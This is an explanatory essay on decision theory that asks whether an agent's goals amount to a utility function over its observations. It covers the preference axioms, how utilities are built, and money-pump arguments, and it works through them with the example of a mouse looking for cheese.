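# Whether an Agent's Goals Are a Utility Function over Its Observations

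## Stating the claim and the terms it uses

A utility function assigns a real number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. The idea comes from economics and decision theory, and its modern form dates from the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from a person's preferences among gambles. An agent, in this literature, is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a shopper, a mouse, a chess program, or a neural network. A utility function over observations assigns numbers to things the agent might observe, or to whole sequences of observations and actions. The claim that an agent's goals are such a function means that all the agent wants is to make the function's expected value high.

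The best-known form of the claim comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is the reward. The hypothesis has enough standing that Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call it one of their field's three dogmas.

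Sutton's sentence is ambiguous in two places. The first is the word "received". Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that the agent may be able to compute the reward from its own observations, or an outside observer, typically the designer, may have to supply it. The reward is a function of the agent's observations only in the first case. The second is the phrase "well thought of", which could mean anything from a convenient way to describe goals to a fact about what goes on inside the agent. Most of the confusion in this subject comes from switching between those two meanings.

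### A mouse and some cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses an example of a mouse, slightly adapted here. The mouse stands in the middle of a corridor. Cheese lies at the left end or the right end with equal probability. The mouse cannot see the cheese but can smell which side it is on, and then moves left or right.

An observation is what the agent receives from its environment at one step, here a smell from the left or from the right. An action is what the agent then does. A history is the sequence of observations and actions from the start up to some moment, such as "smell left, move left". The environment is a rule $e$ that gives the probability of each next observation after each history, and the policy is a rule $\pi$ that gives the probability of each action, given the history and the latest observation. Multiplied together step by step, the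 two rules fix how likely every history is. In the notation of Bowling and colleagues, with $o_i$ for the observation and $a_i$ for the action at step $i$:

$$\Pr(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_n,a_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} e(o_i\mid o_1,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})\;\pi(a_i\mid o_1,a_1,\dots,o_i)$$

Suppose the mouse moves towards the smell 80% of the time, and we assign a utility of +1 to histories in which it reaches the cheese and −1 to all others.

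| History | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| smell left, move left | 0.4 | +1 |
| smell left, move right | 0.1 | −1 |
| smell right, move right | 0.4 | +1 |
| smell right, move left | 0.1 | −1 |

The middle column is a lottery, a probability distribution over outcomes. Its expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability, which here is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A mouse that always followed its nose would get 1, and a mouse that tossed a coin or always went left would get 0.

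A preference relation is an ordering that specifies, for any two lotteries, which one the agent ranks at least as high. It includes lotteries the mouse can't bring about. For example, "smell left, move left" with certainty is a lottery, but no policy produces it in a corridor where the smell comes from the right half the time. Bowling and colleagues deliberately define goals without reference to the environment. The environment only limits which lotteries the agent can bring about, so an experimenter who watches the mouse sees only a small part of the ordering.

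In a longer corridor, the mouse smells and moves twice. A reward function assigns a number to each step, say +1 for a move towards the smell and −1 for a move away, and the agent adds these numbers over time. The value function is the expected sum of future rewards from a given situation under a given policy. A mouse that moves towards the smell 80% of the time gets an average reward of 0.6 per step, so the value at the start is 1.2. If the second reward counts for half as much, the value is 0.9.

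A utility function over whole histories is less restricted than this. It could rank histories in which the mouse turns round above those in which it keeps going the same way. If the mouse smells the same thing at both steps, scoring each step separately can't reproduce that ranking, because the value of the second move depends on the first. Representing a utility function by rewards per step therefore requires extra conditions, which are covered later.

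### What the numbers mean

The table assigned utilities without deriving them from anything. A representation theorem derives them from preferences. It states that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is the standard example, and its axioms are consistency conditions, such as a ban on preferences that run in a circle. The online essay *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) calls the theorem's economy surprising, because one number per outcome encodes the agent's preferences over uncountably many lotteries. Four numbers are enough for the one-step mouse.

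The theorem does not fix those numbers completely. If every utility is multiplied by 10 and increased by 3, cheese is worth 13 and no cheese −7, but every lottery keeps its rank. The ratios between differences in utility also stay the same. If a stale crumb has utility 0 on the original scale, halfway between −1 and +1, the mouse is indifferent between the crumb for certain and an even chance of cheese or nothing. On the new scale the crumb has utility 3, which is again halfway, so the mouse is still indifferent. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (Bonanno, 2015) describes such a function as a tool for representing a ranking, "nothing more than that", and says it would make no sense to ask a person what her utility function is.

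Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, turn this into a general account by borrowing a distinction from linguistics. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax, the form of the expression, but have the same semantics, the state of affairs they describe. Rewards and utilities are syntax on this account. A reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences that it and the other rewards jointly encode, which in reinforcement learning are preferences over policies. Two functions whose numbers differ throughout can therefore have the same meaning, because they can encode the same preferences.

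Small changes to a reward can also unintentionally change the preferences it expresses. Suppose an experimenter encourages the mouse by adding a bonus for every step nearer the cheese. If there is no penalty for steps back, the best policy may be to pace back and forth forever, collecting the bonus on each approach. Subtracting the same amount for each step back preserves the original preferences. Abel and Ho give the example of a marathon runner who enjoys beating yesterday's time and does not mind slipping back. They attribute the exact condition to a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues, which says that the added reward must be a difference in "potential" between one situation and the next.

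Different forms of reward can express the same preferences, and some make planning much easier than others. Anyone who searches a network for its utility function therefore has to allow for rescaled and reshaped versions of it.

People have long disagreed about whether there is anything to search for. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha, 2015) contrasts a mentalistic reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent preferences. Philosophers tend to favour the mentalistic reading and economists the behaviouristic one.

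### Three claims that need different evidence

A person who asserts that an agent's goals are a utility function over its observations may mean any of the following.

1. The as-if claim: some utility function reproduces the agent's preferences, whatever happens inside the agent.
2. The prediction claim: a particular utility function, which the observer can write down in advance, predicts what the agent does, including in situations nobody has tried yet.
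3. The internal claim: the agent's network holds the function as an internal representation, a quantity that carries the utility, and uses it to choose actions.

Evidence for the as-if claim is a set of preferences wide enough to check against the axioms. Getting this evidence is difficult because representation theorems start from preferences, while an observer usually has only behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a mathematical paper on attributing goals and beliefs to systems, describes a circular problem in which an observer must know an agent's beliefs to infer its preferences from its choices, and must know something about its preferences to infer its beliefs. A mouse that walks away from the smell of cheese may dislike cheese, or it may like cheese and think a draught is carrying the smell from the other end.

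Supporting the prediction claim requires forecasts and a record of their accuracy. MacDermott and colleagues call behaviour goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis of optimising that function predicts it well. They allow for imperfect optimisers and compare the prediction with a coin toss. On their scale, the 80% mouse scores 0.19, a mouse that never errs scores 0.69, and a random one scores 0. They acknowledge that the score covers only the situations the agent meets. A mouse that chases any strong smell would score just as well in a corridor where cheese is the only thing that smells.

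The remedy is to change the environment and see how the agent responds. Psychologists have long done this with rats. They move the water in a maze and see whether the rat stops going to the old spot, which they take as a sign of a goal, or keeps going out of habit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, which had to steer to a goal square on a text grid. One variant removed a door but left its key on the grid. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. A utility function that counts only reaching the goal square does not predict that pattern.

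Establishing the internal claim requires finding a quantity inside the network that tracks the utility and showing that the network's choices depend on it. Arghal and colleagues give two reasons why behaviour is not enough. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and an agent with quite different goals may behave well because that happens to serve them. The usual first step is to train a probe, a small model that reads some quantity off a network's internal activations. Probes on the grid-world model recovered a coarse map, with the rough positions of the agent and the goal, and plans several moves long. A maximiser would need something like this map and these plans, but they are not themselves a utility function.

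The three claims cannot be ordered so that each implies the next. For example, a clumsy mouse could compute the utility of every outcome correctly and still choose badly. The internal claim would then be true of the mouse, but forecasts based on its utility function would be poor.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that measures of goal-directedness capture anything objective. The mouse in the corridor might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and all three hypotheses predict the same moves. They conclude that a goal-directedness score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right for the as-if and prediction claims, but it does little to undermine them, since they are claims about fit. The internal claim is less vulnerable because we can test whether altering a quantity inside the network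 changes the choices. But someone still has to decide whether the quantity stands for cheese or for food, and Rajcic and Søgaard note that methods that use a network's internals share this problem.

### The mouse with a card

A utility function can represent and predict an agent's choices without being part of the agent. Suppose two mechanical mice look for cheese in a corridor. The first is a maximiser. When it smells cheese, it works out where each move would lead, compares the utilities of the results and picks the move with the higher utility. The second uses a lookup table, a card with the lines "smell left, move left" and "smell right, move right". The mice always make the same choice in the corridor, so an experimenter would infer the same preferences from both, and the same utility function represents and predicts both without error. But only the maximiser contains the function, since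 the other mouse's card assigns no number to cheese.

An observer can tell the two mice apart by crossing the tunnels, so that each passage leads to the opposite end, and letting both mice sense the change. The maximiser reverses its moves, while the mouse with the card moves as before and goes hungry. Rohin Shah's 2018 essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* draws the same contrast using noughts and crosses. A program that searches for the best move and a program with a giant table of moves play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. A reader objected that some goal-directed process must have filled in the table. That is true, but the process and its goal are outside the table.

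The builder can keep adding lines to the card, first for crossed tunnels and then for each further change. Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could be exactly alike in actual and potential behaviour while only one of them is intelligent, because they process information differently. The same reasoning applies here, so no amount of matching behaviour entails the internal claim.

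The card soon becomes impractically long because it needs one line for every sequence of smells so far. A mouse that smells and moves 20 times needs about two million lines, and one that does so 300 times needs more lines than there are atoms in the observable universe. Broad success in new situations is therefore decent evidence against a plain table. It is much weaker evidence for a utility function, because the three-word rule "follow the smell" covers all 300 steps and contains no utilities either.

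### The order of the tests

Anyone who wants to make the claim about a particular agent, or to judge it, can put these questions in turn:

1. Do the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, and if so, what function do they yield?
2. If the agent breaks an axiom, must it lose by doing so?
3. Does the function range over whole histories, single observations or states of the world?
4. Does the fit rule out any behaviour, or would every possible agent have passed?
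5. Does the network contain the function, and does it use it to choose?

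## Testing the preference axioms and constructing the utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes four axioms about how an agent ranks lotteries. Bowling and colleagues state them for lotteries over histories. Most of what follows uses only three histories of the mouse, which I name by their endings: cheese, crumbs and nothing.

Write $A \succsim B$ when the agent ranks lottery $A$ at least as high as lottery $B$, and $A \sim B$ when it is indifferent. The mixture $pA+(1-p)B$ runs lottery $A$ with probability $p$ and lottery $B$ otherwise. For all lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$:

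1. Completeness: $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both.
2. Transitivity: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
3. Independence: for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA+(1-p)C \succsim pB+(1-p)C$.
4. Continuity: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there is some $p$ between 0 and 1 for which $pA+(1-p)C \sim B$.

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence means that if the mouse prefers cheese to crumbs, it should still choose cheese when a coin flip gives it its choice on heads and nothing on tails. This holds however the coin is weighted, because tails brings the same result either way. Continuity means that an outcome ranked between two others is exactly as good as some gamble between them, so some chance of cheese, with nothing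 otherwise, is exactly as good as crumbs for certain.

The theorem is that a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that

$$A \succsim B \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(h_i) \ge \sum_i q_i\,u(h_i)$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that $A$ and $B$ give to history $h_i$. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation, the name for the rescaling to $au+b$, with $a$ positive, that left the mouse's rankings unchanged earlier. Rewards for each step need a fifth axiom, about time.

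### From indifference points to numbers

An experimenter measuring the mouse's utility function can choose two values freely, because the theorem does not fix the zero or the unit. Let $u(\text{cheese})=1$ and $u(\text{nothing})=0$. The experimenter then offers the mouse a choice between certain crumbs and a chance of cheese, and varies the chance until the mouse has no preference. If that happens at 0.4, then $u(\text{crumbs})=0.4$.

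That number lets us predict choices the mouse has not yet faced. Suppose it must choose between a 0.5 chance of cheese and a 0.9 chance of crumbs, and gets nothing otherwise. The expected utilities are 0.5 and $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$, so the mouse should choose the chance of cheese. We can reach the same answer without using utility. Crumbs are as good as a 0.4 chance of cheese, so by independence a 0.9 chance of crumbs is as good as a 0.36 chance of cheese, which is worse than a 0.5 chance.

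If the mouse chooses the crumbs, $u(\text{crumbs})$ would have to be at least $0.5/0.9$, or about 0.56, to fit that choice. A small error in measuring the 0.4 can't explain the gap. The mouse's preferences may violate independence or transitivity, or it may have misjudged the odds, changed its tastes between the tests, or chosen by accident. Repeating both tests helps distinguish an accidental choice from the other explanations.

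### Why the construction works

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* proves the theorem for finitely many outcomes. The proof that any agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms is short. Expected utilities are real numbers, so any two can be compared and the agent's preferences can't form a cycle. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which has the higher expected utility. Expected utility also changes smoothly as the probabilities change.

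The other direction builds the function:

1. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, so there is a best outcome $b$ and a worst outcome $w$. Independence extends this to lotteries, none of which beats $b$ or falls below $w$. If the agent is indifferent between $b$ and $w$, it is indifferent between everything, and a constant function will do.
2. Otherwise a larger chance of $b$ beats a smaller one. Compare a 0.7 chance of $b$ with a 0.5 chance, with $w$ as the alternative. The two lotteries agree except in a 0.2 share of cases, where the first gives $b$ and the second gives $w$. By independence that share settles the matter.
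3. By continuity, every lottery $A$ is as good as some chance $U(A)$ of getting $b$ rather than $w$. By step 2 there is only one such chance, and better lotteries have higher ones.
4. Now mix $A$ and $B$ with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. Independence lets us swap each for its equivalent chance of $b$. The mixture is then as good as a chance $pU(A)+(1-p)U(B)$ of $b$, which is the average of the two values. Apply this to a lottery's separate outcomes and $U$ becomes an expected utility.
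5. Suppose another function $v$ also represents the preferences. History $h$ is as good as a chance $u(h)$ of $b$, so $v(h)=v(w)+[v(b)-v(w)]\,u(h)$. That is $u$ multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

Because of Step 5, the utilities represent more than the order of the mouse's preferences. Taking their square roots keeps cheese above crumbs and crumbs above nothing, but it raises crumbs from 0.4 to about 0.63. A mouse with those utilities would strictly prefer crumbs for certain to a 0.4 chance of cheese, whereas our mouse is indifferent.

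Histories can be of any finite length, so there are infinitely many of them and there may be no best or worst one. In that case the proof above fails, because it starts from a best and a worst history. A companion set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare shows that a linear utility function exists anyway.

### Gaps and circles

Suppose there is cheese at one end of the corridor and a warm nest at the other. The mouse may prefer neither and yet not be indifferent. The experimenter can test this by adding a crumb to the cheese. An indifferent mouse would now choose the cheese, since any improvement breaks a tie, but a mouse with a gap in its preferences may still favour neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the human example of a person torn between the army and the priesthood, who still prefers neither when the army salary is slightly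 higher. An observer who mistakes the gap for indifference will conclude that the mouse violates transitivity rather than completeness, because it would seem indifferent between cheese and nest, and between nest and cheese with a crumb, yet it prefers cheese with a crumb to cheese alone.

In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy the other axioms but not completeness, there is still a function that gives the preferred lottery a higher expected utility whenever the agent has a preference. But the function also ranks lotteries that the agent does not rank, so it overstates what the agent wants. The remedy is to keep every function that respects the agent's preferences. If these functions disagree about which of two lotteries is better, the agent does not rank those two.

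A set of functions needs a further rule before it yields a choice. Suppose two functions describe the mouse, one that leans towards food and one that leans towards warmth:

| Option | Food function | Warmth function |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 1 | 0.3 |
| Nest | 0.3 | 1 |
| Dry corner with crumbs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smaller piece of cheese | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule permits any option that ranks highest on at least one function, here the cheese or the nest. Aumann suggests permitting any option that no single alternative beats on every function, which adds the dry corner. A still looser rule excludes an option only if its highest value is below another option's lowest. That permits even the smaller piece of cheese, although it has a lower value than the whole piece on both functions. A forecast for such a mouse is therefore a list of permitted options, which may be too long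 to be very useful.

Cyclic preferences are a worse problem because no utility function can represent them. If the mouse prefers cheese to crumbs, crumbs to seeds and seeds to cheese, a utility function would need $u(\text{cheese})>u(\text{crumbs})>u(\text{seeds})>u(\text{cheese})$, which no numbers satisfy. An observer can still record the mouse's choice from each pair, but those records don't predict what it will choose when all three foods are on offer. The next section examines whether such preferences must also leave the mouse worse off, as in the money-pump argument.

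### Outcomes with no price

Continuity fails when an agent refuses any risk of some outcome, however small the risk and however large the gain. Suppose the mouse regards an owl this way, so that any chance of an owl makes a lottery worse than every lottery without one. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study this case in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, building on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner. An agent that satisfies the other three axioms still maximises expected utility, but the utility of an outcome is a ranked list of numbers, which is finite if there are finitely many outcomes. The agent compares two lotteries by the first number in each list, and uses the second only if the first numbers tie.

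Two numbers per outcome are enough to represent the mouse's preferences. The owl gets $(-1,0)$, and each safe outcome gets 0 followed by its ordinary utility, so cheese is $(0,1)$ and crumbs are $(0,0.4)$. A 99.9% chance of cheese with a 0.1% chance of the owl has an expected utility of $(-0.001, 0.999)$. Getting nothing for certain is $(0,0)$, which is better because its first number is higher, so the mouse turns down the gamble.

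No single utility function can represent these preferences. If the owl is assigned a utility of −1,000, the mouse will give up guaranteed crumbs for cheese whenever the risk of the owl is below about 6 in 10,000. Assigning the owl a lower number reduces this threshold but never brings it to zero.

Much of the usual theory still holds without continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite environment, if later rewards count for less, some fixed rule assigning an action to each situation is optimal from every starting point, just as with ordinary rewards. This result does not hold for an agent that maximises food subject to a cap on the risk from the owl. That goal violates independence as well as continuity, and its best policy may have to randomise.

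They also concede that goals that allow no trade-offs may be rare in practice. I think this understates the difficulty. Almost any two routes through a field differ slightly in their risk of owls, so nearly every choice would depend only on the first number, and food would hardly ever count.

### Agents that care about risk

The common-ratio test uses two choices to check independence. First the mouse chooses between crumbs for certain and a 0.5 chance of cheese. Then it chooses between a 0.2 chance of crumbs and a 0.1 chance of cheese. The second pair is the first pair with an 80% chance of nothing mixed into both options, so independence requires the mouse to pick the same food both times. If it takes the crumbs the first time and the cheese the second, it violates independence, because the first choice requires $u(\text{crumbs})>0.5$ and the second requires $u(\text{crumbs})<0.5$.

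Each lottery is a point on a graph, with the probability of crumbs on the horizontal axis and the probability of cheese on the vertical axis. If an agent satisfies the axioms, lotteries it considers equally good lie on a straight line, and all such lines are parallel. In each test, the two options lie on a line of slope −0.5. If the agent's own lines are flatter than that, it prefers cheese in both tests, and if they are steeper, it prefers crumbs in both. An agent can prefer cheese in one test and crumbs in the other only if its lines bend or differ in slope.

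People do switch in the paradox that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million, but most also prefer \$1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires $0.1\,u(\$5\text{m}) > 0.11\,u(\$1\text{m})$ and the second requires the reverse.

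One replacement for expected utility is the risk-weighted version that the philosopher Lara Buchak developed. Put a lottery's outcomes in order from worst, $x_1$, to best, $x_n$. The agent starts from the guaranteed minimum and adds each improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well:

$$u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(\Pr(\text{at least } x_i)\big)\,[u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})]$$

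If $r(p)=p$, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent has an $r$ that curves upwards, so that gains it gets only in the luckiest cases count for less than their probability. Take $r(p)=p/(2-p)$ and keep $u(\text{crumbs})=0.4$:

| Lottery | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| Crumbs for certain | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 chance of cheese | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 chance of crumbs | 0.08 | 0.044 |
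| 0.1 chance of cheese | 0.10 | 0.053 |

The right-hand column reproduces the switch, but not every cautious $r$ would. With $r(p)=p^2$, the first choice requires $u(\text{crumbs})$ to be above 0.25 and the second requires it to be below 0.25, so no value satisfies both.

The risk-weighted mouse's indifference point also gives the wrong utility, because it depends on both how much the mouse likes crumbs and how much it dislikes risk. The mouse is indifferent between crumbs for certain and a 0.57 chance of cheese, although its utility for crumbs is 0.4. An experimenter who assumed the axioms would record its utility for crumbs as 0.57 and wrongly predict that it takes the 0.2 chance of crumbs over the 0.1 chance of cheese.

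The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of why one might want to separate an agent's attitude to risk from how much it values each outcome. One coffee drinker can't tolerate a second cup. Another would enjoy the second as much as the first but hates to risk having none. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two, and expected utility theory can explain both preferences only by giving the second cup less utility than the first.

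We can keep expected utility by describing the outcomes more finely. "Nothing, after turning down certain crumbs" may be worse than plain "nothing", in which case the mouse that switches has not contradicted itself. A utility function over histories can already make this distinction if the mouse observes the offer and refuses it by acting, because both are then part of the history. But finer descriptions could make almost any reversal consistent with expected utility. They also require the mouse to rank odd lotteries, such as one that ends in "nothing, after turning down certain crumbs" when nobody offered certain crumbs. The experimenter therefore has to decide before the test which differences between histories matter.

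### When nobody supplies the probabilities

All of this assumes that the mouse knows the odds, but in many corridors it has to guess. The statistician Leonard Savage handled this case in 1954 by starting with preferences over acts. An act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, so "go left" means cheese if the cheese is on the left and nothing if it is on the right. Savage showed that preferences over acts that satisfy his axioms determine a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformation.

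Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same results whenever an event does not happen, their ranking depends only on their results when it does.

An experimenter can infer the mouse's probabilities from its preferences by using a wheel with ten slots, if the mouse doesn't care which slot it bets on. If the mouse is indifferent between "cheese if the cheese is on the left" and "cheese if the wheel stops on one of these seven slots", its probability for the left is 0.7. This works only if cheese is worth the same to the mouse wherever it finds it. If cheese on the left were worth twice as much as cheese from the wheel, the same indifference would imply a probability of 0.35. Savage's axioms rule out that possibility. Ruling it out may be a mistake when outcomes are histories, because finding cheese on the left and finding it on the right are different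 histories, and the agent may not value them equally.

People also break the sure-thing principle, as Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, yet they would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that black is less probable than red, and the second implies the opposite. One alternative replaces the single probability function with a set of them and values each bet at its lowest expected utility across the set. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, a bet on red is worth 1/3, black 0, "black or yellow" 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/3, which matches what most people choose.

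Reinforcement learning often has the opposite problem, where the rewards are known but the agent's beliefs are not. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) starts from rewards and derives probabilities.

| Theorem | Starts from | Derives |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | preferences and probabilities | utilities |
| Savage | preferences | utilities and probabilities |
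| Sunehag and Hutter | preferences and rewards | probabilities |

Their agent decides whether to accept contracts. A contract lists the reward, positive or negative, that the agent will get for each possible event. They call the agent rational if it meets four conditions:

1. It finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
2. It finds a contract acceptable exactly when it finds the reverse contract, with every sign flipped, rejectable.
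3. If it accepts two contracts, it accepts their sum, and any positive multiple of either.
4. It accepts any contract that can't lose, and never accepts one that is certain to lose.

So there is exactly one set of probabilities, adding up to 1, such that the agent accepts every contract with a positive expected reward and rejects every contract with a negative one. Suppose the mouse is indifferent between accepting and rejecting a contract in which it gains 3 if the cheese is on the left and loses 7 if it is on the right. Then $3p=7(1-p)$, so its probability for the left is 0.7. It should accept a contract in which it gains 1 on the left and loses 2 on the right, and reject one in which it gains 2 on the left and loses 5 on the right.

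Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to agents whose actions affect what happens. When the number of steps is fixed, the agent in effect makes a single choice among complete plans of action. Its preferences then imply a probability for each future sequence of observations, given the history so far and the actions to come. These probabilities are the agent's implicit beliefs about the environment rule $e$ from the previous section.

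The third condition is strong: it requires a mouse that accepts a small gamble to accept the same gamble a thousand times larger, which is reasonable only if the rewards already measure utility. The theorem therefore can't show that an agent has a utility function, because it assumes one. The first condition is also demanding, as Sunehag and Hutter make clear. An agent with only one task may need no probabilities, and may get by on rough beliefs, such as that one pizza company is more often on time than another. They add that the probabilities are only implicit even in an agent that meets every condition. Such an agent might be a dog or a set of rules, and might make its decisions without calculating probabilities.

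### What a finite record can show

Each choice in a record implies an inequality between expected utilities. Suppose cheese has utility 1 and getting nothing has utility 0. If the mouse takes a 0.5 chance of cheese over crumbs for certain, $u(\text{crumbs})$ is at most 0.5, and if it takes crumbs over a 0.3 chance of cheese, $u(\text{crumbs})$ is at least 0.3. A record fits the axioms if some assignment of utilities satisfies all the inequalities. Ten well-chosen tests can narrow $u(\text{crumbs})$ to within a thousandth.

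A few choices are enough to refute the axioms. Two strict preferences can do so in the common-ratio test, and three can if they form a cycle. But no finite number of choices can establish the axioms, because they apply to every lottery, and there are uncountably many lotteries over just cheese, crumbs and nothing.

Some violations of the axioms cannot be detected in a finite record of choices. Suppose the smallest risk of the owl that the mouse has ever refused is one in a million. An ordinary utility function that puts the owl at −1,000,000 or lower will fit that refusal, even if the mouse would refuse every smaller risk too. More generally, if an agent ranks its goals strictly, a function with a large enough weight on the first goal will fit any finite record of its choices. Gaps in preference are also hard to see, because a mouse in a corridor always does something, even if it only sits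 still. The experimenter has to look for them indirectly, by adding crumbs to one side and checking whether the mouse's choice ever changes.

Refutations have their own weakness because they assume that each choice reveals a preference. A mouse that has just eaten may no longer want what it wanted before, and if outcomes are whole histories, it is no longer choosing among the same outcomes. With a computer program, the experimenter can avoid this problem by restarting the program from the same saved state before each test.

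Slips are harder to avoid. Suppose a mouse prefers the gamble on cheese in both common-ratio tests but picks the wrong option 20% of the time. It will take crumbs first and cheese second in 16% of trials ($0.2 \times 0.8$), and so seem to break independence. It will make the opposite switch equally often. A single switch is therefore weak evidence when an agent makes mistakes. If slips are equally likely in both tests, a clearly higher rate of one switch than the other is evidence against independence.

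## Checking whether an agent that breaks the axioms must lose

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows what follows when an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, but gives no reason to expect that they will. The usual argument is that an agent that breaks the axioms throws away things it wants, so a capable agent wouldn't break them. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument for a general audience in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson made it much more carefully in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

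Both rely on dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative does better in at least one case and never does worse. A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent into a dominated strategy through choices that its own preferences recommend or allow.

### Paying to go in a circle

The mouse prefers cheese to crumbs, crumbs to seeds, and seeds to cheese. It has some cheese and ten tokens. It can exchange the tokens for bedding, and it will pay one to swap its food for a food it prefers.

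| Trade | Food afterwards | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | cheese | 10 |
| cheese for seeds | seeds | 9 |
| seeds for crumbs | crumbs | 8 |
| crumbs for cheese | cheese | 7 |

The mouse has its cheese back but has lost three tokens. It would have done better to refuse every trade, whichever of the three preferences we think it should give up. Yudkowsky points out that the tokens can stand for time spent going round in a circle, which the agent loses and no one gains.

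Inconsistent exchange rates cause the same kind of loss. In another of his examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with.

An online objection, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, points out that the pump in the table works only if the agent treats every choice as its last. Gustafsson agrees that the agent must know all the offers in advance, since losing to someone who knows more than you do is no sign of irrationality. If the mouse knows the offers, and refusing any trade ends the series, it can use backward induction, predicting its last choice first and working back. It would accept the third trade, so accepting the second leads to cheese and seven tokens, while refusing the second leaves it with seeds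 and nine. It prefers seeds to cheese, so it would refuse the second trade. It therefore accepts the first trade and stops there, having given up one token for seeds that it wanted more.

Gustafsson's answer is to ask for the payment at the start. The mouse again has cheese and ten tokens. It gets up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Pay one token to keep the cheese.
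2. Swap the cheese for crumbs, free.
3. Swap the cheese for seeds, free.

The mouse would take the seeds at the third offer. At the second, it would be choosing between crumbs now and seeds later, so it would take the crumbs. At the first, it is choosing between cheese with nine tokens and crumbs with ten, so it pays a token to keep the cheese. Yet if it had refused all three offers, it would have kept the cheese and all ten tokens. A longer series of such offers can extract any sum, provided that the mouse's preferences stay the same as it gets poorer.

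The mouse could avoid losing the token by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. But at the third offer it would have to turn down seeds even though it prefers them to cheese. Gustafsson rejects this kind of resoluteness because he thinks only what the agent can still reach should affect its choice. An engineer could still build a mouse that sticks to its plans, and that mouse wouldn't lose the token.

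Describing the outcomes more finely is another way to escape the argument, as it was in the common-ratio test. A mouse that enjoys swapping has lost nothing by completing the cycle of trades. Gustafsson replies that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. That standard applies to rational agents, but an experimenter wants to know what this mouse cares about. One way to find out is to charge the mouse a token to swap cheese for identical cheese. If it refuses, it doesn't enjoy swapping for its own sake.

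### A lever for the cautious mouse

Yudkowsky describes a similar money pump for agents that violate independence. The cautious mouse from the last section, which switched from crumbs to cheese in the common-ratio test, stands in front of a gate that opens with probability 0.2. If the gate opens, the mouse gets crumbs when a lever is set to "crumbs" and a 0.5 chance of cheese when it is set to "gamble". The lever starts at "crumbs", and moving it costs a token.

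Before the gate opens, the mouse has a 0.2 chance of crumbs but prefers a 0.1 chance of cheese, so it pays a token to move the lever. If the gate then opens, the mouse prefers certain crumbs to a chance of cheese, so it pays another token to move the lever back. It loses two tokens if the gate opens and one if it stays shut, but would have lost none by leaving the lever alone.

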